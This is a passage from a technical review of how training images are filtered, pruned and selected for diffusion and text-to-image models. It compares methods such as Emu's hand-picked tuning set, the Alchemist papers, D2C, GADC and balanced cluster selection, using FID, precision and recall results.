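The retention ratio is a poor guide to how strict a filter is, because the starting pools differ, and an already cleaned collection loses less when filtered again. The two strictest pipelines in the table both combine a minimum resolution with a minimum aesthetic score. In ROVI, only 2.1% of the images that were large enough also reached an aesthetic score of 5.75.

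A retention ratio also cannot show whether filtering helped. MOSS-Image compared training with and without an extra filter, and the results were worse with it. Most technical reports give their thresholds but no such comparison, so the stronger evidence for selectivity comes from a later stage of training.

### Pretraining and tuning

Text-to-image models usually learn in at least two stages. Pretraining uses hundreds of millions or billions of images and teaches the model what things look like. Tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set. Filtering the images can have very different effects in the two stages.

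If a pretraining filter removes every picture of a subject, the model has nothing to learn it from. Removing the same pictures during tuning mainly changes the model's default look, because the model has already seen them. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) call pretraining "knowledge learning" and tuning "quality learning". They hypothesize that a well-pretrained model can already make beautiful images but does not do so reliably. They also admit that tuning may not repair gaps from pretraining, such as objects the model never learned properly.

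This is a good reason to filter gently at first and strictly later. In *Mage-Flow*, the aesthetic threshold rises from 4.5 in the first stage of pretraining to 5.5, then 6.0, then 6.5 for tuning. The limit on the watermark score falls from 0.5 to 0.05. *Lens* reports discarding only images with aesthetic scores below 3 before pretraining, and leaves most of the polishing to later training. The pipeline in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) has seven stages that become more selective as training proceeds. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes setting aside 1 billion images for the stages after pretraining.

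Knowledge and default look are not fully separate. During tuning, the small set becomes the new training distribution, and a long enough run would pull the model all the way towards it. Dai and colleagues stop after at most 15,000 updates, even though the loss is still falling, because longer runs make the model less general. At 64 images per update, that is up to 480 passes over a set of 2,000 images.

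### Emu and its 2,000 photographs

Dai and colleagues at Meta used their model Emu to argue that a few thousand excellent images are enough for the tuning stage. They pretrained Emu on 1.1 billion images. For tuning, they used automatic filters to cut a pool of billions of images to a few hundred million. They then balanced the subjects, so that portraits, food, animals and landscapes all appeared, and used signals such as the number of likes to get down to 200,000.

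General human annotators then cut the set to 20,000 images by removing anything mediocre, and photography specialists picked the best 2,000. The specialists looked for balanced composition, directional light and strong colour contrast, and asked whether each picture was among the best they had seen of its subject. The team wrote new captions for all 2,000.

Five annotators then compared images from the model before and after tuning. On 1,600 standard prompts, they found the tuned model's image more appealing 82.9% of the time and the pretrained model's 15.4% of the time. On 2,100 prompts based on real use, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. The tuned model also followed the prompts better, perhaps because its new captions were more accurate.

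Dai and colleagues also varied the size of the tuning set by drawing random subsets of the 2,000 images, and they compared each tuned model with SDXL, a leading public model at the time.

| Tuning images | Wins against SDXL on visual appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

The first hundred images account for 84% of the improvement. This fits the idea that the model learns a general look from tuning, since it cannot learn much about the world from 100 photographs.

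The experiment is weaker evidence that the selection itself matters. Every subset came from the same hand-picked 2,000 images, so the table shows that small sets can work and that more images of equal quality help a little. Dai and colleagues did not tune on 2,000 random images, or on the 20,000 that the specialists narrowed down. For the tuning stage, they also raised a training setting called noise offset from 0.02 to 0.1, which they say makes high-contrast images easier to produce and so adds to visual appeal. Part of the gain may come from this setting or the new captions. Neither seems likely to explain a margin as large as 82.9% to 15.4%, but a random baseline would have shown whether they do.

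### Yandex's Alchemist

Emu's tuning images stayed private. Startsev and colleagues at Yandex wanted to make a public set without having people inspect every candidate. They started with about 10 billion web images and filtered them for safety, resolution and obvious defects, which left about 1 billion. Removing duplicates and applying a finer quality score left about 300 million. They set the threshold on that score partly by checking which subjects remained, to avoid a bias towards architecture and interiors.

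Startsev and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to make the final selection. The model's attention layers link each word of a prompt to parts of the image. The researchers gave the model a slightly noisy copy of each image with a long prompt of keywords such as "complex", "cinematic" and "blurry", and recorded how strongly each layer responded to each word. They had also sorted 1,000 images by hand into a better and a worse group. For each combination of layer and word, they counted how often an image from the better group produced a stronger response than one from the worse group. They kept the combinations that separated the groups best and scored each image by summing its responses over them. The 3,350 highest-scoring images became the dataset, about one in every 3 million of the original pool.

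They tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of public text-to-image models, on this set. Three annotators compared each tuned model with the original on 500 prompts. The table gives each tuned model's win rates, along with FD-DINOv2, a variant of FID that uses DINOv2 embeddings (lower is better).

| Model | Aesthetic wins | Complexity wins | Fidelity wins | FD-DINOv2 before | FD-DINOv2 after |
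|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 64% | 78% | 47% | 131.5 | 129.8 |
| SD 2.1 | 69% | 81% | 56% | 129.3 | 95.6 |
| SDXL | 61% | 78% | 51% | 73.4 | 97.4 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 57% | 67% | 50% | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 62% | 72% | 41% | 91.4 | 80.9 |

The tuned models clearly made prettier and busier pictures. Fidelity, meaning here freedom from visible defects, barely changed for most models and fell for the largest. Startsev and colleagues suggest that richer scenes have more places where defects can appear. Prompt-following did not change significantly, partly because they chose among training checkpoints to avoid significant declines.

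Alchemist has better controls than Emu. Annotators preferred the look of the Alchemist models 56% to 60% of the time over models tuned on 3,350 images from LAION's high-scoring collection. Relaxing the selection to about 19,000 images made the output of all five models less attractive. Relaxing it to about 7,000 did the same for every model except SD 3.5 Large, which did about as well as with the stricter set. Strict selection therefore seems to matter in tuning, beyond the effect of training a little longer. Still, none of the controls was a random sample from the filtered pool.

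Startsev and colleagues also replaced the diffusion-based score with conventional predictors of aesthetics, quality and complexity, and selected the same number of images. Models tuned on that set produced images that looked almost as good, losing 46% to 63% of comparisons on aesthetics. But they followed prompts much worse, and annotators preferred the Alchemist models for prompt-following in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Startsev and colleagues blame very strict thresholds for skewing the content of the set. Ordinary aesthetic filters can therefore select a set of images that scores very highly on looks but is too narrow to tune a model well.

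### Learning which images help

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, an unrelated work with the same name, select images for pretraining as well as tuning. They do not specify what a good image looks like. A small network called a rater learns to give each training image a weight, with the aim of lowering a generator's loss on a separate validation set. Finding the best weights exactly would mean retraining the generator after every change to the rater, so they use a shortcut:

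1. They train a small generator, the proxy, on the training images for a while.
2. They continue with two copies. The reference copy $\hat\theta$ learns only from training images, while the main copy $\theta$ also learns from the validation set.
3. The rater, with parameters $\mu$, gives each image $x_i$ in a batch a weight $W_i(\mu)$. The weights determine how much each image counts in the proxy's training. A further component adjusts them for the quality of the batch as a whole.
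4. The rater compares the two copies' losses $L$ on each image and updates itself by $$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\,\big[L(\theta;x_i)-L(\hat\theta;x_i)\big]\,\nabla_\mu W_i(\mu),$$ where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the copy that saw the validation set does better on an image, the image's weight goes up.
5. The trained rater scores the whole dataset, and the images go into a ranking from highest to lowest.
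6. A step called Shift-Gsample discards the top of the ranking and draws from the rest at random, with the highest probability for images somewhat past the middle.

The last step looks odd because it discards the images that the rater ranks highest. The reason is probably a simplification in step 4. Ding and colleagues assume that the reference copy's loss is close to zero, which leaves only $L(\theta;x_i)$ in the brackets. The rater then ranks images with a low loss highest, meaning those that are easy to predict. The top fifth of the ranking is full of plain backgrounds, and the bottom tenth is cluttered and chaotic. Training on the top 20% gave an FID of 48.2, against about 20.7 for a random 20% and 18.2 for the full method, so the ranking is useful only with a hand-designed rule for selecting images from it.

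The main experiment trained a generator with 300 million parameters for three passes over its data. The full dataset contained 30 million LAION images. GenEval tests whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear in the image.

| Training images | Hours | FID | Caption match | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 million | 65.3 | 17.48 | 0.2336 | 0.2752 |
| Random 15 million | 34.6 | 19.70 | 0.2220 | 0.2632 |
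| 15 million by aesthetic score | 34.6 | 17.36 | 0.2299 | 0.2604 |
| 15 million by Alchemist | 34.6 | 16.20 | 0.2325 | 0.2645 |
| 6 million by Alchemist | 13.1 | 18.22 | 0.2277 | 0.2367 |

Training on the half of the data that Alchemist selected gave a better FID than training on the full set, in about half the time, but slightly worse results on the other two measures. The ordinary aesthetic filter did surprisingly well for a much simpler method. It achieved two thirds of Alchemist's FID improvement over random selection, although its GenEval score was slightly below random selection's. When Ding and colleagues instead tuned a pretrained model on 6 million images, Alchemist's advantage over random selection shrank to 0.43 FID points.

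### How much does filtering add?

An ablation in *Diff-Aid* (2026) tested how much the quality of training images matters. Diff-Aid is a small add-on that adjusts how strongly the image generator FLUX responds to each word of a prompt. Its developers trained it on 77,252 examples, keeping only those where people's preference was clear and the preferred image was a real photograph or came from a strong generator. They then repeated the training with weaker images from SD 1.5 mixed in.

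FLUX alone scored 10.42 on HPSv3, a network that predicts human preferences. The add-on raised this to 10.74 with the mixed data and to 10.84 with the filtered data. Filtering contributed 0.10 points, about a quarter of the total gain, and the design of the add-on contributed the rest. The effect of filtering might be larger in full tuning, because the developers froze FLUX itself, which limits how much bad data could hurt it. But when a new model has both a new architecture and a carefully filtered dataset, it would be a mistake to credit the filter with most of the improvement.

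### Does quality tuning reduce variety?

Emu and the two Alchemist papers report no direct measure of diversity, such as recall or the Vendi score. Dai and colleagues saw no loss of generality across their prompts, and Startsev and colleagues saw no noticeable decline in diversity among their example images. Both observations mostly concern whether the model can still draw what a prompt asks for, which it could do even if it drew the same handsome doctor every time the prompt was "a doctor".

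Some indirect evidence suggests a drawback. In *Sparse-LaViDa*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tuned an existing image model on a mixture that included 20 million text-to-image pairs, most chosen for high aesthetic and caption-match scores. The model's score on HPSv2, an earlier preference predictor, rose from 0.271 to 0.297, but its FID worsened from 6.68 to 8.11. Similarly, in Yandex's experiment with SDXL, annotators preferred the tuned model, but its FD-DINOv2 worsened by a third.

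These numbers can't establish how much variety was lost. FID and FD-DINOv2 both combine fidelity and diversity in one score, and the mixture Li and colleagues trained on also included synthetic images and other tasks. All these scores also compare the models' output with MJHQ-30K, a set of polished images generated by Midjourney, rather than with the models' original training distribution. A model that stopped producing ordinary snapshots could therefore score better.

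The evidence of lost diversity is clearer for more aggressive tuning, which trains the model to maximise an aesthetic score directly. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) notes that earlier work often found reduced diversity when this went too far, which it calls diversity collapse. Training on a fixed set of attractive images should reduce diversity less, because the set itself contains some variety. *Lens* also reports that the prompts for reward-based tuning must cover the original training distribution, or the model gets worse at some kinds of request.

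A direct test would not take much work. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies diversity loss in reward-based tuning, describes generating 40 images for each of 40 prompts and measuring the average distance between images that share a prompt. Doing this before and after quality tuning would take 1,600 images from each model. By comparison, Dai and colleagues' annotators judged image pairs for 3,700 prompts.

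## The case for a small subset that matches the whole

Density-based selection and quality filters deliberately change the mix of images. Some researchers want to keep the mix and reduce only the number of images. A diffusion model learns the whole distribution it trains on, so a distortion in the subset carries over to what the model generates. On this view, a good subset has the same variety of images as the full dataset, in the same proportions.

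A random subset matches the whole dataset on average, but very small subsets are uneven. If one photograph in ten of some animal shows it from behind, ten random photographs will miss that view 35% of the time. Deliberate selection should be able to avoid such gaps. Huang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with subsets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 images, or 10, 50 and 100 per class.

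### Why two classical methods do badly

K-center selection starts from one image and repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already chosen. Herding repeatedly adds the image that brings the subset's average embedding closest to the average of the full set. Both are established ways to pick a representative subset, according to *C2TC* (2026), which deals with tabular data instead of images.

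Suppose the portraits in the invented collection differ only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and nine in ten lie between 4 and 6. If K-center starts at 5, it next adds the darkest and the brightest portraits, then two near 2.5 and 7.5. Four of its first five picks therefore come from the tenth of the collection that lies outside the 4 to 6 range. Herding has the opposite weakness. It only matches the collection's average, which is about 5, so five near-identical portraits at 5 score as well as a varied set with the same average.

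Huang and colleagues trained DiT-L/2, a diffusion model built on the transformer architecture, on subsets from each method. The table gives the FIDs.

| Images kept | Training steps | Random | Herding | K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 69.9 |
| 50,000 | 300,000 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 71.3 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 37.4 |

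K-center performed worst throughout. Herding beat random selection early in training but fell behind it later, as expected from a subset that is easy to learn but lacks variety.

Cui and colleagues also measured precision and recall for K-center with 10,000 images. Precision was 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the outputs fell outside the region that real images occupy. Recall was 0.34, the highest of any method in that setting. The high recall may be partly an artefact, because the spheres used to calculate it grow when the generated images lie far apart.

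### D2C: sampling from easy to hard

Huang and colleagues presented their own method, Diffusion Dataset Condensation or D2C, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its selection step ranks images by how hard they are to denoise. A pretrained diffusion model receives each image $x$ with its class label $c$ at several noise levels $t$, and the score is the average error of its noise predictions:

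$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2.$$

Images with low scores tend to be clean pictures on simple backgrounds, and images with high scores are often cluttered or ambiguous. D2C sorts the images in each class from lowest score to highest and takes every $k$-th one, starting with the easiest, until it has enough.

With $k=1$, the subset contains only the easiest images. Huang and colleagues found that a small $k$ sped up early training, but random selection overtook it later because the subset lacked variety. A large $k$ added more of the difficult images, and beyond some point FID got worse again. The best $k$ was 96 for 10,000 images and 16 for 50,000, roughly in inverse proportion to the subset's size.

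Another experiment helps explain why a spread of difficulty works. Huang and colleagues cut the ranked dataset into blocks of 10,000 images and computed the FID between each block and ImageNet's validation images. Blocks from the middle matched the validation images much better than blocks from the easy and hard ends. But training on images around the median of each class gave worse results than training on images sampled at intervals. The easy images apparently add something that the middle ones lack.

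The intervals don't reach the end of the ranking, though. Huang and colleagues say a typical class has about 1,200 images. With $k=16$ and fifty picks, the last pick is at position 784, so the hardest third of the class never enters the subset. With $k=96$ and ten picks, the last pick is at position 864. The method avoids only the hard end, since the first pick is always the easiest image in the class, although Huang and colleagues describe it as avoiding both extremes.

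This could greatly affect rare content. If the invented collection were treated as one class, and the 100 street photographs were harder to denoise than the 900 portraits because of their busier backgrounds, the street photographs would fill the last tenth of the ranking. A selection that stopped two thirds of the way down would include none of them.

Cui and colleagues object to ranking by difficulty more generally, because one number can't describe the shape of a distribution. Two very different images may be equally hard to denoise. They measured how well the subsets covered two ImageNet classes by the share of images that were at least as close to a selected image as to their own tenth-nearest neighbour. D2C's subsets covered 5.7% and 4.3%. If those subsets held ten images per class, a random sample of the same size would cover about 8% by a rough calculation, so D2C would represent the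 classes worse than random selection.

The score also requires a diffusion model that has already learned the data. Huang and colleagues used DiT-XL/2, a large model trained on all of ImageNet. Someone with a new collection would have to find or train a suitable model before pruning it. Huang and colleagues also scored text-to-image data from LAION with SDXL and found a similar spread of difficulty, but they didn't train a text-to-image model on the resulting subset.

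### How much of D2C's gain comes from selection?

In its second step, D2C gives the model more information about each selected image. A language model turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into an embedding that supplements the class label. DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a much larger collection, supplies features for each image, and an extra loss term pushes the diffusion model's internal features towards them. The diffusion model therefore learns from 10,000 images and from some of what the other two networks learned in their own training.

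These additions account for much of D2C's performance. In an ablation by Huang and colleagues, FID was 37.07 with neither, 9.01 with the text embedding alone, and 7.62 with both.

Huang and colleagues' main result is a model that reached an FID of 4.3 after 40,000 training steps on 10,000 images. They report that REPA, a method that uses similar visual features but trains on the full dataset, needed about 100 times as many steps to reach the same FID. The small size of the subset must account for part of that difference, since even models trained on random subsets of 10,000 images can reach a good FID after enough training, possibly because they memorise the images.

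Cui and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they gave D2C's added features to random subsets too. With 10,000 images and 100,000 steps, the features cut the FID of random selection from 35.9 to 4.6. Replacing the random images with D2C's selection lowered it only to 4.2. The random subset was slightly better than D2C's with 50,000 images, at 14.0 against 14.8, and clearly better with 100,000, at 19.8 against 22.6.

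D2C again had the better FID, 4.8 against 6.0, when training on 50,000 images continued to 300,000 steps. The selection may therefore have some lasting value, but with 10,000 images it improved FID far less than the added features did.

### Optimal transport as a measure of resemblance

Cui and colleagues presented Geometry-Aware Dataset Condensation (GADC) at ICML 2026. Unlike D2C, GADC searches directly for a subset that resembles the full class in embedding space. It measures resemblance with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

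Suppose each selected image is a warehouse and each image in the full class is a customer. The $m$ warehouses hold equal shares of one tonne of sand, and the $n$ customers each want an equal share of it. The cost of moving sand from a warehouse to a customer is the amount moved times the squared distance between their embeddings. The lowest possible total cost measures how badly the warehouses are placed. It is high when a group of customers has no warehouse nearby, and it rises when warehouses crowd together, because some of their sand has to travel far.

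Ordinary, balanced optimal transport must match every image in the full dataset to the selected subset. When the subset is very small, outlying images can account for most of the average squared distance. Suppose 95 of 100 images are at a squared distance of 1 from their nearest selected image, and the other five are at a squared distance of 100. If every image can be matched to its nearest selected image, the average is $0.95\times 1+0.05\times 100=5.95$, and the five outliers contribute 84% of it. Minimizing this average would therefore tend to move selected images towards the outliers.

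Cui and colleagues consider this a mistake when the subset is tiny, and they use a one-sided partial version instead. Every warehouse must still ship all its sand, but a customer may receive less than an equal share or slightly more. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount sent from selected image $x_i$ to real image $y_j$, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \pi_{ij}=\frac1m,\qquad \sum_i \pi_{ij}\le\frac{\kappa}{n}.$$

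The capacity factor $\kappa$ limits how much each real image can receive. At $\kappa=1$, each image must receive an equal share, as in the balanced version. Cui and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1.05. In the example, each of the 95 ordinary images can receive 1.05% of the sand, or 99.75% in total, and the five odd ones receive the remaining 0.25%. The transport cost falls to about 1.25, and the odd images account for only a fifth of it.

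The full objective has two more terms. One compares the mean and variance of the subset's embeddings with those of the whole class. The other penalises images that a classifier doesn't confidently assign to their labelled class, such as mislabelled or badly blurred ones.

### The greedy and swap stages

There are roughly $4\times10^{24}$ ways to choose ten images from a class of 1,300, so nobody can check them all. Cui and colleagues search in two stages:

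1. The greedy stage starts with an empty subset. At each step it tries every remaining image and adds the one that gives the best value of the objective, until the subset is full.
2. The swap stage goes through the selected images in order. For each one, it tries every unselected image as a replacement and makes the best swap if that improves the objective. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, or until no swap helps.

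The second stage helps because an early greedy pick can become a poor choice as more images are added to the subset. For example, the first pick has to represent the whole class by itself, so it tends to be a compromise. With 10,000 images, swapping improved FID from 3.82 to 3.43 and recall from 0.25 to 0.28. With 50,000 images, it improved FID from 12.87 to 11.01 and precision from 0.61 to 0.68, while recall stayed at 0.57.

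The search takes fairly little compute. GADC took 5.5 hours to select 10,000 images on one consumer graphics card, compared with 41.9 hours for D2C. Nearly two thirds of GADC's time went to loading the images and computing embeddings.

### How well GADC works

The table shows results for DiT-L/2 on ImageNet at 256×256. All three selections use D2C's added text and visual features.

| Images kept | Training steps | Selection | FID | Precision | Recall |
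|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | Random | 4.63 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | D2C | 4.20 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | GADC | 3.43 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | Random | 14.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | D2C | 14.81 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | GADC | 11.01 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | Random | 19.80 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | D2C | 22.55 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
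| 100,000 | 100,000 | GADC | 17.09 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 50,000 | 300,000 | Random | 6.02 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50,000 | 300,000 | D2C | 4.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 300,000 | GADC | 3.34 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

FID gets worse as the subset grows. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of training steps, which means the model sees each image 1,280 times with the smallest subset but only 128 times with the largest. The rows are therefore useful for comparing selection methods at one size, but not for deciding how many images to keep.

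GADC beats random selection on all three scores in every row, which is unusual. DeVries and colleagues' density-based selection improved FID and precision but reduced recall. D2C also has slightly lower recall than random selection in each comparison here. GADC is therefore the best evidence so far that a carefully chosen subset can improve quality without losing coverage.

However, the recall advantage is small and depends on how many images the researchers generated for the evaluation. When Cui and colleagues generated 10,000 images instead of 50,000, recall with the smallest training subset was 0.68 for random selection and 0.69 for both other methods. With 50,000 training images, GADC still had higher recall than random selection in the 10,000-image evaluation, at 0.69 compared with 0.65.

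GADC selects with Inception-v3 embeddings by default, so it could have the same unfair advantage in FID as DeVries and colleagues' method. Cui and colleagues repeated the selection with three other networks and got FIDs between 3.42 and 3.47, so the choice of Inception-v3 makes almost no difference. All four networks are classifiers, though, so the experiment doesn't test very different kinds of embedding.

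The term for the mean and variance matters more for FID than optimal transport does. Removing it raised FID from 3.43 to 4.62, while removing optimal transport raised it to 3.82. This is not very surprising, because FID itself compares the means and covariances of embeddings. Optimal transport matters more for precision, which fell from 0.78 to 0.72 without it. Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the whole objective with one that mainly matches the average embedding, much as herding does. This gave an FID of 4.34, slightly better than random selection with the same added features. Matching the mean is therefore a weak strategy, but not as weak as herding's very poor scores suggest.

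### What happens to the tail

The results support GADC as a way to choose a small training set, but it doesn't preserve the whole distribution, because partial transport is designed to leave sparse regions unmatched. Cui and colleagues divided the images in each of two classes into twenty equal groups by density. Balanced transport sends 5% of the mass to each group. Partial transport with $\kappa=1.05$ sent 0.68% to the sparsest group in one class and 0.94% in the other. The next sparsest group received 4.6% and 4.2%, and nearly all the rest slightly more than 5%.

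About 5% of the images therefore lose most of their influence on the selection. In the invented collection, again treated as one class, the 900 portraits could take up to 94.5% of the mass. If the street photographs were harder to match, their share could fall from 10% to 5.5%, and with a $\kappa$ of 1.12 it could fall to zero.

The scores barely reflect this loss. The balanced version had an FID of 3.54, compared with 3.43 for the partial version, and both had a recall of 0.28. But recall is a fraction of the real images, so losing the sparsest 5% could lower it by at most 0.05, and a model with a recall of 0.28 probably already misses most of those images. A curator who cares about unusual images could use balanced transport, which scored only 0.11 worse on FID and 0.03 lower on precision. Cui and colleagues warn that condensing a dataset may underrepresent minority patterns.

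The matching also happens only within each class. GADC takes the same number of images from every class, which suits ImageNet because its classes are similar in size. If the invented collection had separate labels for portraits and street photographs, GADC would select equal numbers of each and lose the original 9:1 ratio. To match the whole collection, a curator would have to select images from each class in proportion to its size.

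### A satellite dataset and a different kind of representativeness

Researchers sometimes call a subset "representative" even when they have deliberately changed the proportions. *RS-Prune* (2025) describes a method for satellite images, which include a great deal of cloud, desert and open sea. The method first computes the entropy of each image's grey levels, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with grey level $k$. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one with many different grey levels has high entropy. The method discards the low-entropy images.

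It then assigns the remaining images to about 200 clusters, whose centres come from smaller datasets that experts have labelled by type of scene. It keeps the same number of images from each cluster, choosing those closest to the centre, or all of them if a rare scene has too few. This produces a balanced collection of typical scenes, so the mix of images differs from the original both between clusters and within them.

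The main test used Git-10M, a set of 10.5 million satellite images. After 100,000 training steps, the model trained on all of them had an FID of 45.3, and one trained on a random 30% had an FID of 43.9. Training on the 30% chosen by the method gave 28.5, so the improvement came from the choice of images. In a separate comparison of pruning ratios, FID fell from 127.9 with no pruning to 61.3 with 85% of the images removed, then rose slightly to 63.6 at 90%.

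Much of the gain seems to come from the entropy filter. After 60,000 steps, keeping the 30% of images with the highest entropy improved FID from 61.7 to 32.9 without clustering. With 85% of the images removed, adding the clustering step to the filter improved FID from 68.8 to 61.3 on Git-10M, but only from 59.5 to 59.0 on another satellite dataset.

FID is a doubtful measure here because the reference set consists of 5,000 images that the researchers selected for high quality. If that selection also favoured detailed scenes, a model that had never learned clouds or open sea would get a better score for it. *RS-Prune* doesn't report recall, which could reveal such a gap. It does report results for the Git-10M models after further training on two practical tasks. The pruned model's FID was only 1% better than the full-data model's for sharpening blurry satellite images and 3% better for generating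 images from land-cover maps.

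## The case for equal shares from every cluster

A subset that matches the whole collection keeps its imbalances. Briq and colleagues give the example of a driving dataset in which most of the footage shows uneventful motorway traffic, while the scenes an engineer wants to simulate, such as a car overtaking too closely, are rare. They make the same argument about groups of people who seldom appear in a training set. Their remedy is balanced cluster selection, which takes the same number of images from every cluster.

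Suppose k-means sorts 13,500 images into clusters of 10,000, 3,000 and 500. The smallest cluster can supply only 500 images, so equal shares means taking 500 from each, or 1,500 in total, which is 11% of the collection. A proportional selection of 1,500 images would take 1,111, 333 and 56, so it would discard 444 images from the smallest cluster that equal shares would keep.

With $k$ clusters, $s$ images in the smallest and $|S|$ images overall, the retention ratio under equal shares is

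$$r = \frac{s\,k}{|S|}.$$

If k-means also produced a stray cluster of 20 images, equal shares would leave only 80 images out of 13,520.

### How Briq and colleagues compared the criteria

Briq, Wang and Kesselheim tested balancing in 2024 as part of a wider comparison of pruning criteria. They used CelebA-HQ, with 28,000 portraits in 24 clusters, and ImageNet, with 1,000 clusters. Their model was a transformer trained by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise.

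Every model on a given dataset had the same training budget, regardless of how many images it was trained on. On ImageNet, the budget was 120,000 updates of 256 images each, which took 20 hours on four high-end graphics processors. On CelebA-HQ, it was 220,000 updates of 32 images each. Pruning therefore saved no training time in these experiments, but it increased the number of times the model trained on each image. The ImageNet budget amounts to about 26 passes over the full dataset, or 256 passes over a tenth of it.

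Four of the criteria came from research on classifiers, and each needs a short training run beforehand to score the images. Briq and colleagues also trained a model on the images at the opposite end of each ranking. When half the data is pruned, the two subsets share no images, so if a score picks out useful images, the model trained on its selection should clearly outperform the model trained on the opposite end.

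| Score | Images it keeps | FID on CelebA-HQ compared with the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss monotonicity | Those whose loss rises most often from one pass to the next | About the same |
| GraNd | Those with the largest gradients, which pull hardest on the network's weights | Better |
| EL2N | Those with the largest loss | Much worse |
| MoSo | Those whose gradients agree best with the average gradient | Worse |

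Only GraNd passed this test on CelebA-HQ, and on ImageNet its inverse did better. The EL2N result makes sense for a generator, because images with a high loss in a diffusion model tend to lie in sparse regions. MoSo required the most computation of the four because it needs several extra networks to compute its scores, and reversing it gave better results.

The remaining criterion was clustering on CLIP or DINO embeddings. Its main version selected images proportionally from each cluster, taking those nearest the centre. Other versions took images from the middle of each cluster or from its edge.

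### Different results on ImageNet and CelebA-HQ

On ImageNet, nearly every pruning criterion improved FID, and for most of them the improvement grew as more images were removed. Keeping the images nearest the cluster centres worked best, giving an FID about 5 points better with 90% of the data removed than training on the full dataset. DINO embeddings worked better than CLIP embeddings up to 75% pruning and worse beyond it. Keeping images from the edges of the clusters gave far worse results.

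The Vendi score fell markedly once clustering removed more than 75% of the images. The model with the best FID therefore also produced a narrower range of pictures, as one would expect after a tenfold reduction that favours the most typical images in each cluster.

Most of the criteria also beat random choice on ImageNet, and so did most of their inverses. The opposite ends of a ranking are unlikely to both contain the most useful images. Each end may instead be more uniform than a random sample, and so easier to learn in a short training run.

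On CelebA-HQ, random choice did about as well as the deliberate criteria or better. It kept a good FID even with 90% of the images removed, which left only about 2,800. By then every other criterion had become much worse. Clustering had the best F-score up to about 50% pruning. Random choice lost some F-score beyond 75%, although its FID hardly changed. Briq and colleagues suggest that random choice did well because it covers the whole distribution.

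They also checked for memorisation on CelebA-HQ by measuring the distance from each generated face to the nearest training image in CLIP's embedding space. The average was 5.78 with all the data and 5.60 with a random tenth, which suggests little copying. Even so, some generated faces reproduced training images, at distances of around 3, and with 95% of the data removed the average itself fell to about 3. On ImageNet, they noticed copies when they inspected a few outputs at 99% pruning.

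### Proportional against balanced selection

To test balancing, Briq and colleagues trained one model on a proportional selection and another on a balanced selection of the same total size. The table gives the FIDs.

| Dataset | Proportional | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 34.46 | 42.63 |
| ImageNet | 12.82 | 12.88 |

Balancing made almost no difference on ImageNet, which is unsurprising because its categories are already similar in size. On CelebA-HQ, it made FID considerably worse. Briq and colleagues consider FID unsuitable here because it measures distance from the original, skewed dataset and so penalises the change that balancing is meant to make.

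Their evidence that balancing worked consists of example images and a plot in which the generated faces form more even groups than after proportional selection. They did not count how many of the generated people belonged to each demographic group, so the experiment cannot show who benefited or by how much. The higher FID could reflect a better balance, worse images, or both.

The paper also defines its pruning ratio incorrectly. The formula it gives, $s\times k/|S|$, is the share of images kept. It reports ratios of about 70% for CelebA-HQ and 85% for ImageNet. If these were shares kept, the smallest ImageNet cluster would hold about 1,020 images when the average is 1,200, which would be remarkably even for k-means. If they are shares discarded, the smallest clusters hold about 180 images on ImageNet and 350 on CelebA-HQ. The second reading is much more plausible, and it means that the balanced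 CelebA-HQ model learned from only about 8,400 faces.

### Later experiments favour balancing

Two years later, members of the same group got the opposite result on CelebA-HQ. In the workshop paper *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) kept half the portraits and again compared proportional with balanced selection.

| Training images | FID |
|---|---|
| All | 24.24 |
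| Random half | 25.25 |
| Proportional half, nearest the centres | 25.19 |
| Balanced half, nearest the centres | 22.80 |
| Proportional half, furthest from the centres | 27.96 |
| Balanced half, furthest from the centres | 26.77 |

The balanced half beat the full dataset, and it beat the random half by about 2.4 points. The random baseline varied by only about 0.4 points across three runs. Proportional selection did no better than random choice, so the improvement seems to come from balancing the clusters rather than from choosing typical images within them.

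Milder pruning probably explains much of the reversal. Keeping half of CelebA-HQ in equal shares would require about 583 images from each of the 24 clusters, but some clusters have fewer than that. The rest come from larger clusters, so the subset is only partly balanced, and it contains far more faces than the 2024 subset. However, the training setup also changed, so comparing the two sets of results cannot establish how much of the reversal is due to milder pruning.

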